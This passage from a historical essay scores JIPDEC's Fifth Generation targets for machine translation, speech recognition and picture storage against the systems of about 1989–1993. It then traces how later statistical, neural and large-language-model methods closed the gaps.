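| Several languages | English and Japanese in regular use; others mostly experimental | Partly met |
| 100,000 words | Many dictionaries of more than 300,000 entries | Met, if technical terms count |
| 90% accuracy | About 80% of sentences claimed for specially adapted systems | Not met on the sentence reading; otherwise undefined |
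| Every step from composing to printing | Working links to publishing systems at some sites, with gaps | Partly met |
| At most 30% of human cost | Usually 65% to 75% after correction | Not met, except perhaps in a few cases |

Technical terms should probably count towards the 100,000 words, since JIPDEC had planned a database of them. The general dictionaries alone mostly fell short of that number. A bigger dictionary also improved quality less than the target implied, because a system with 300,000 entries still had to resolve ambiguities, such as who was holding the gun in a sentence.

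The companies came closest to the target on the steps from composing to printing. Toshiba's system scanned a document, set the pictures aside, translated the text and put the pictures back. Digital Equipment's manuals kept their formatting codes through translation, which saved much of the cost of laying them out again. Elsewhere, manual work could still interrupt the process. JICST needed two weeks of typing to enter the final translations of every 1,000 abstracts.

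The accuracy target is the hardest to score. JIPDEC left accuracy undefined, as did others. In 1984 坂本 said that nobody could measure translation quality quantitatively, so researchers could not set a proper standard. Nagao was still calling for a standard in 1989. On the sentence reading, the claims of 80% miss the target even if accurate, and the JAPIO test suggests that they were too high.

One could also read JIPDEC's wording as a division of labour, with the machine doing 90% of the work and translators the other 10%. Translators would then have to produce ten times as much as before. Those at Digital Equipment went from 5 pages a day to 11.4, so the machine took over about 56% of the work. A typical productivity gain of 30% means the machine took over about 23%. On this reading, the systems fell far short of the target.

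The Canadian system METEO had reached something like 90% long before the deadline, but on an exceptionally easy task. It had been translating weather forecasts from English into French since the 1970s, and its output needed changes in only about 4% of cases. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and repeat the same patterns.

The target also required low cost and accuracy together. Uncorrected output cost well under 30% as much as human translation by 1989, and carefully corrected output could be as accurate as the customer wanted, but none of the users the panel described achieved both across general text.

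### How later systems closed the gap

The Japanese researchers the panel met expected steady progress over the next five years but no breakthrough. Nagao foresaw a gradual move towards systems that reason with stored knowledge, much as JIPDEC had. The methods that eventually succeeded, which were marginal at the time, learned from existing translations and did not need hand-written rules.

Kyoto University and the research institute ATR were already testing a simple version, which looked for a similar phrase in a store of translated examples. ATR tried it on the Japanese particle *no*, which links two nouns and can correspond to "of", "for", "in" or no word in English. With about 2,000 examples, the program chose correctly 78% of the time, whereas always using "of" would have been right about 20% of the time.

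IBM went further and translated French into English using statistics alone. For a French sentence *f*, its program searched for the English sentence *e* that maximised P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). The first factor is how likely *e* is to occur in English, and the second is how likely *f* is as a translation of *e*. The program estimated both from large collections of text. In 1992 Carbonell and colleagues judged it far less accurate than SYSTRAN, the leading American rule-based system. More text and faster computers changed that, and by the late 2000s Google was offering free statistical translation among dozens of languages. This met the target's requirement for several languages and cut the price of uncorrected output to almost nothing.

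Statistical systems built sentences from short phrases, which worked poorly between Japanese and English because their word order is so different. Neural networks handled this much better because they process the whole source sentence before producing the translation. Google moved its Japanese–English service to a neural network in November 2016. In 1992, the panel had remarked that Japanese translation researchers were paying very little attention to neural networks.

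Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of general text, then made it possible to use context from beyond a single sentence. If an earlier paragraph mentions that the victim was armed, a model can use that fact to translate "the man with a gun". It can also follow instructions about terminology and keep a document's layout. These models have made it routine to translate a whole document, from draft to formatted copy.

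Machine translation probably became able to meet the target of 90% accuracy, counted by sentence, for manuals and abstracts between the switch to neural networks in 2016 and the spread of large language models from about 2023, though any date is an estimate. Contracts, patents and literary prose are harder to translate, and even at 90% accuracy the remaining sentences can contain a serious error.

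Whether machine translation meets the cost target now depends almost entirely on how much checking the customer wants. With no human check, it costs far less than 30% of the human price. In 1989 Nagao reported that an experienced translator needed about 20 minutes to produce a rough English version of a 150-word page. To meet the target with a full check, a reviser paid the same hourly rate would have six minutes to read the original, compare the translation and correct it. That is feasible for a clean page of a manual, but checking every clause of a contract could easily take longer.

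## Speech and picture systems measured against their targets

By the early 1990s, machines could recognise more than 10,000 spoken words and store 100,000 pictures, but they could not hold a natural conversation or tell a user what an ordinary photograph showed. Most of JIPDEC's numerical targets were achievable near the deadline, while the abilities it described in words took another 20 to 30 years.

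### Speech recognition around 1981

MITI had already funded the Pattern Information Processing Systems project, which ran from 1971 to 1980, cost about 22 billion yen, and covered research on characters, pictures, solid objects and speech. The work on characters built on an earlier MITI project, which led to ASPET/71, a machine by Toshiba and the Electrotechnical Laboratory that read poorly printed English text at high speed. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *OCR ASPET/71*, the machine's methods are still important in character recognition.

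Speech systems were further behind. 亘理 (Watari), of Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, reports that Kyoto University was working on a "phonetic typewriter" for single syllables as early as 1959. In 1978 a Japanese manufacturer released a recogniser for strings of words, which workers used to enter data when their hands were full, such as when sorting parcels.

Dictation was harder. In 1980 Fujitsu built a machine that took spoken text one syllable at a time. Nara, Kimura and Loken-Kim (1991), in *Automatic Speech Recognition Research at Fujitsu*, recall that it was never widely used because it was slow and made people speak unnaturally. Also in 1980, Shirai, Fukazawa and colleagues, in *A Trial of Japanese Text Input System Using Speech Recognition*, described a system at Waseda University that used speech as its main input and a keyboard as a backup.

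The best-known American system was Harpy, which Carnegie Mellon University completed in 1976 with money from the US defence research agency, DARPA. Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5% of the sentences that five speakers read to it. It did so well partly because its grammar allowed only about 33 words, on average, to come next at any point in a sentence. JIPDEC's interim target for its speech input hardware was 500 to 1,000 words, no more than Harpy's vocabulary, but its final target was about 10,000 words, about ten times Harpy's.

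### Why the demands conflict

Hitachi's engineers set out the open problems in *Recent Speech Recognition Technologies* (1981). A recogniser should be small and cheap, and work anywhere, for anyone, with continuous speech and any vocabulary. Each requirement is difficult to meet and makes the others harder.

Vocabulary size alone is a poor measure of how hard a speech recognition task is. A larger vocabulary contains more words that sound alike, but context rules out most words. Researchers therefore use "perplexity", the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to choose between. A system with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a perplexity of 60 in effect has to pick one word out of 60 at each step.

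Continuous speech has no gaps between words, so the machine has to identify each word and find where it begins at the same time. With a vocabulary of 1,000 there are 10³⁰ possible strings of ten words, far too many to check one by one. Neighbouring sounds also change each other. For instance, Japanese speakers often drop the last vowel of *desu* and say something like "dess".

Speakers differ in pitch, accent and the shape of the mouth and throat. The simplest way to handle these differences was to have each user record every word in advance. At two seconds a word, recording 12,000 words would take nearly seven hours.

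Manufacturers therefore gave up one requirement to meet another. In 1990 Fujitsu sold a recogniser that handled up to 12,000 words, but only from a registered speaker. Its recogniser for unknown callers recognised 17 words: the ten digits and seven commands such as "yes" and "no". Nara and colleagues put the vocabulary limit for recognising whole sentences at about 1,000 words. In a March 1993 report on speech processing, JIPDEC wrote that commercial products could recognise only up to about 100 words from unknown speakers.

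English dictation systems could avoid the problem of continuous speech by having the user pause after every word. Nara and colleagues considered this unrealistic for Japanese, which attaches very short particles and endings to its words. They aimed instead for a pause after each phrase, such as a noun with its particle.

### How statistics replaced hand-written rules

Early systems relied on knowledge that researchers wrote by hand. Kiyohiro Shikano's experimental question-answering system, the subject of his thesis *会話音声自動認識システムに関する研究* (1981), had rules for how sounds change, a dictionary, a parser, an inference component and a model of the conversation. Fujitsu was still writing rules for sound changes in 1990. Its researchers derived 317 rules from recordings of ten people saying 1,000 words each, and these covered 97.6% of the changes in recordings of 36 people.

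That is good coverage, but a list of possible changes does not show how likely each one is, and every change it allows makes more words sound alike. Statistical systems deal with this by using probabilities. For a recorded sound *o*, the program looks for the words *w* that maximise P(*w*) × P(*o* | *w*), a formula of the same form as IBM's for translation. Nobuaki Minematsu explains in *日本語ディクテーションにおける基礎技術* that P(*w*) replaced hand-written grammars, and P(*o* | *w*), the probability of the sound given the words, replaced stored samples of each word.

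The usual way to estimate the second factor was a hidden Markov model. For the Japanese word *hai* ("yes"), a simple model has three states, one for each sound. Each state has its own probabilities for the sounds it can produce. The program cuts the recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second, and at each slice the model either stays in its state or moves to the next. If the speaker is slow, the model stays longer in the state for "a". To train the model, a program matches recordings to the states, recalculates the probabilities from the match, and repeats this until the probabilities barely change.

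For the first factor, researchers counted how often words follow one another in a large body of text. The Japanese words for "bridge" and "chopsticks" are both *hashi*, but they are written with different characters. The program uses the counts to choose the characters for "bridge" if "cross" comes next and those for "chopsticks" if "eat with" does, without any information about what either object is.

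Shozo Makino recalled in a lecture, *音声認識研究今昔* (2008), that many speech researchers at first thought these models too crude for human language. They proposed many refinements based on phonetics and linguistics, but none greatly changed the basic models.

Makhoul, Jelinek and three colleagues explained part of the reason in *White Paper on Spoken Language Systems* (1989), written for DARPA. A recogniser turns sound into a string of words, so anyone can count its errors and compare it with a rival. Nobody had an equally clear definition of the right output for a program that understands meaning. The researchers expected future systems to need hundreds of hours of recorded speech and perhaps 100 billion arithmetic operations a second. JIPDEC was therefore partly right in 1981 that computers were too slow, but speech recognition needed faster arithmetic, and JIPDEC had treated arithmetic as something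 ordinary computers already did well.

### What the systems could do by 1993

DARPA ran the most informative tests. Volunteers read sentences from *The Wall Street Journal* aloud, and research groups ran their recognisers on the same recordings of speakers new to the system. The test with a 5,000-word vocabulary used only sentences made up of words in that vocabulary, while the 20,000-word test included a few words outside its vocabulary, which made some errors unavoidable.

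ATR, a Japanese institute, worked from 1986 to 1993 on a telephone that would interpret between languages. One program turned the caller's speech into text, a second translated it, and a third read out the result. The calls were about registering for an international conference. In January 1993 ATR demonstrated the system in an experiment with Carnegie Mellon, Siemens and the University of Karlsruhe. Shirai (1993) reported in *Trend on the Technical Development of Japanese Speech Recognition* that it had a vocabulary of about 1,500 words, which was typical of Japanese recognisers at the time. He also described an NTT system that handled about 80,000 words, but only for telephone directory enquiries.

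| System | Vocabulary | Speaking style | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory systems, 1989 | 1,000 | Continuous | 5–10% |
| US laboratory systems, 1989 | 20,000 | One word at a time, known speaker | 5% |
| Fujitsu F2360, 1990 | Up to 12,000 | Separate or connected words, known speaker | None given |
| DragonDictate, a US product, 1990 | 30,000 | One word at a time, adapting to the user | No standard test |
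| DARPA newspaper test, 1993 | 5,000 | Continuous reading, unknown speakers | About 5% at best |
| DARPA newspaper test, 1993 | 20,000 | Continuous reading, unknown speakers | About 12% at best |
| ATR's interpreting telephone, 1993 | 1,500 | Pauses between phrases, adapting to the speaker | None given |
| NTT directory enquiries, 1993 | 80,000 | Continuous | None given |

These error rates are not strictly comparable. The 1,000-word systems of 1989 had a perplexity of 60, while the 20,000-word systems had a perplexity of 200. People reading a newspaper aloud also speak more clearly than people talking to each other.

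### Scoring the speech targets

The phonetic typewriter was partly a success. Several systems had vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, and English speakers could buy one in 1990, though using it took patience. But JIPDEC also wanted readable sentences and some analysis of meaning. At an error rate of 12%, only about 8% of 20-word sentences would be free of mistakes, if errors are independent. The best systems in the DARPA tests also took many times as long to process a sentence as the reader took to say it. None of the systems in the table met the harder March 1982 target of 50,000 words with 5% errors.

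JIPDEC did not consider the work finished. In its 1993 speech report, it listed nine applications that it expected in about ten years, including a word processor that takes dictation.

The speech-responding system missed its target by much more. The most natural Japanese system was probably Toshiba's TOSBURG, which took fast-food orders from anyone. Shirai noted that it coped with background noise and badly formed sentences. It did so by listening for only about 50 keywords and ignoring the rest. A system could therefore have a 10,000-word vocabulary or handle something like natural conversation, but none did both. JIPDEC found no reservation service that used speech recognition in 1993, and it expected full understanding of free conversation to take much longer than the dictation machine.

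Speaker identification is harder to score because the term can cover two tasks. One is verification, in which a person claims an identity and the machine checks it. Makhoul and colleagues reported average error rates below 1% for verification, more or less regardless of how many people were enrolled. If JIPDEC meant verification, industry had met the target by 1989.

In speaker identification, the machine has to pick the speaker out of the whole group, so each extra person adds another chance of confusion. Makhoul and colleagues expected at least 90% accuracy with 20 speakers, given 60 seconds of speech from each to train on and 20 seconds to test. At 90%, the chance of confusing the speaker with any one of the other 19 is about 0.55%. If the same chance applied independently to every pair, accuracy would fall to about 74% with 55 speakers, the size of JIPDEC's interim target, and to about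 19% with 300.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic for good recordings. In 1995 Douglas Reynolds of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported 99.5% accuracy with 630 speakers on clean studio speech, but only about 61% when the same recordings were sent over telephone lines. Soon after the deadline, the target was within reach in a quiet room, but not for the telephone enquiries JIPDEC had in mind.

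### Speech since 1993

Dictation arrived sooner than JIPDEC had expected in 1993. According to the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), software for continuous dictation with a large vocabulary went on sale in the United States and Japan in 1997. It attributed this to DARPA's dictation research and faster personal computers. Users usually had to train the software to their voice. Makino remarked in 2008 that speech products had still not become part of everyday life.

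Neural networks then replaced the hidden Markov models, mostly between 2010 and 2020. In 2022 the American company OpenAI released Whisper, a recogniser it had trained on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages. Whisper got about 5% of characters wrong on Japanese sentences read aloud, with no training on the speaker's voice. Current language models can also fix misheard words in a transcript from their context and remove a speaker's false starts, so they cover both possible meanings of JIPDEC's "automatic correction of errors". The phonetic typewriter can be dated to 1997 or to about 2022, depending on how strictly the target is read.

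Natural conversation took longer because a chain of separate programs for recognition, reply and speech leaves awkward pauses and loses the speaker's tone of voice. In 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that takes in and produces sound directly and replies in about a third of a second on average. In 2025 researchers at Nagoya University released J-Moshi, a Japanese model that listens while it speaks, which matters because Japanese listeners constantly make short sounds of agreement while the other person is talking. The target for the speech-responding system, about 10,000 words with natural conversation, was therefore met around 2024. Noise, strong dialects, unusual names and several people talking at once still cause more errors than clear speech from one person.

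### Storing 100,000 pictures

The written target for pictures mostly concerned storage hardware. *Cognitive Information Processing* describes a system that an MIT laboratory built for news agencies around 1980. It kept photographs on a 300-megabyte disk, where editors could crop, enlarge and caption them. At 1 to 10 megabytes a picture, such a disk holds 30 to 300 pictures, so a collection of 100,000 would have needed 330 to 3,300 disks.

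By 1992 a large disk held one or two gigabytes, and the new JPEG standard could shrink a photograph about tenfold with little visible loss. A collection of 100,000 one-megabyte pictures then fitted on about ten disks. A disk took about 20 milliseconds to find a file and read perhaps 2.5 megabytes a second, so a compressed picture of 0.1 megabytes arrived in about 60 milliseconds, within the limit of 100. A picture ten times as large took about 420 milliseconds, which exceeded the limit unless the system spread the picture over several disks. Unpacking a picture for display took extra time, but special chips could keep this short. Cheaper systems kept their pictures on optical discs in a mechanical changer, which took several seconds to swap discs.

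A customer with enough money could therefore have met the target for small pictures by about the deadline, provided that somebody had labelled them.

### Searching by content

In the early 1990s several groups tried to do without labels. A common method compared colours by sorting each picture's pixels into colour groups and recording the share in each group. For two pictures with shares *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*, the similarity is the sum of the smaller share in each group, Σ min(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*).

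Suppose the user's example is a lawn under a clear sky, 60% green and 40% blue. A second lawn under a few clouds, 50% green, 40% blue and 10% white, scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. But a close-up of a green bus against the sky, also 60% green and 40% blue, scores 1.0. The method cannot distinguish a lawn from a bus, though it does find pictures that look similar, which is often useful.

Toshikazu Kato's group at the Electrotechnical Laboratory let users search by drawing a rough sketch, and tried this on about 200 paintings. IBM's QBIC system searched by colour, texture and shape. These experimental collections held hundreds or thousands of pictures, fewer than JIPDEC's target, and the systems also fell short of real image understanding.

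Programs that did recognise things worked only within narrow limits. In 1991 Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland at MIT tested a face recogniser on 16 people. It was right 96% of the time when only the lighting changed, 85% when the head tilted, and 64% when the face appeared at a different size.

### Real World Computing

MITI's next computer programme, Real World Computing, started from this weakness. In *제5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (June 1992), the South Korean policy analyst 황혜란 (Hwang Hye-ran) cited a recent report that listed pattern recognition among the Fifth Generation project's failures. She called the new programme a "sixth generation".

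JIPDEC published the master plan in March 1992. It distinguished logical information processing, which works step by step, from intuitive processing, which handles many uncertain clues at once. Computers had become very good at logical processing, which the Fifth Generation project had tried to extend, but they were still far behind people at intuitive processing. The new programme was to combine the two, with learning from examples as one of its central themes.

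The planners wanted picture systems to have separate modules for colour, shape, position and motion, and to combine the modules' results with knowledge of the scene. They wanted speech systems to understand unknown speakers and handle unfamiliar words. The hardware research covered massively parallel computers, neural networks and optical devices.

The planners had evidently become wary of promises. Their research lists for speech and pictures contain no vocabulary sizes, error rates or retrieval times, and they said the main goal was to explore technologies rather than build a single computer. Different approaches would compete for the first five years, and then the managers would choose among them. This made the programme much less likely to fail than its predecessor, but also harder to judge.

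The emphasis on learning was sound, since learning from examples is what eventually worked. But the programme, which ended in the 2001 financial year, did not produce the breakthrough. Its more lasting products included collections of recorded speech, sounds and music for other researchers to use, and software for linking ordinary computers into clusters.

### Image understanding since then

The breakthrough came from larger collections of labelled pictures and faster arithmetic. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from about 1.2 million labelled examples, 12 times as many pictures as JIPDEC had wanted to store. Its five best guesses missed the correct category for 15% of the test photographs, compared with 26% for the next best entry in the same competition. By 2015 the best networks had an error rate below 4% on this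 measure, slightly better than a person who had practised the task.

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP made it practical to search unlabelled pictures with an ordinary description. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, 512 in a common version, and another turns the description into a list of the same length. The program returns the pictures whose lists are closest to the description's. For 100,000 pictures the lists take up about 200 megabytes, and comparing them all takes about 50 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in roughly ten milliseconds. A search for "a drawing with a ball valve" can therefore finish within JIPDEC's limit of 100 milliseconds, although it can still return drawings of similar parts instead.

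The interface target was for machine drawings and medical photographs, where a user needs answers about the picture as well as the picture itself. Multimodal language models, which take both text and images, can now explain a diagram, read the dimensions on a drawing or describe a scan. MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, includes engineering diagrams and medical pictures. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 84% on it, within the range of 76% to 89% that human experts had reached. A model with a high average score can still misread a dimension or miss a tumour, so engineers and doctors have good reason to check its answers.
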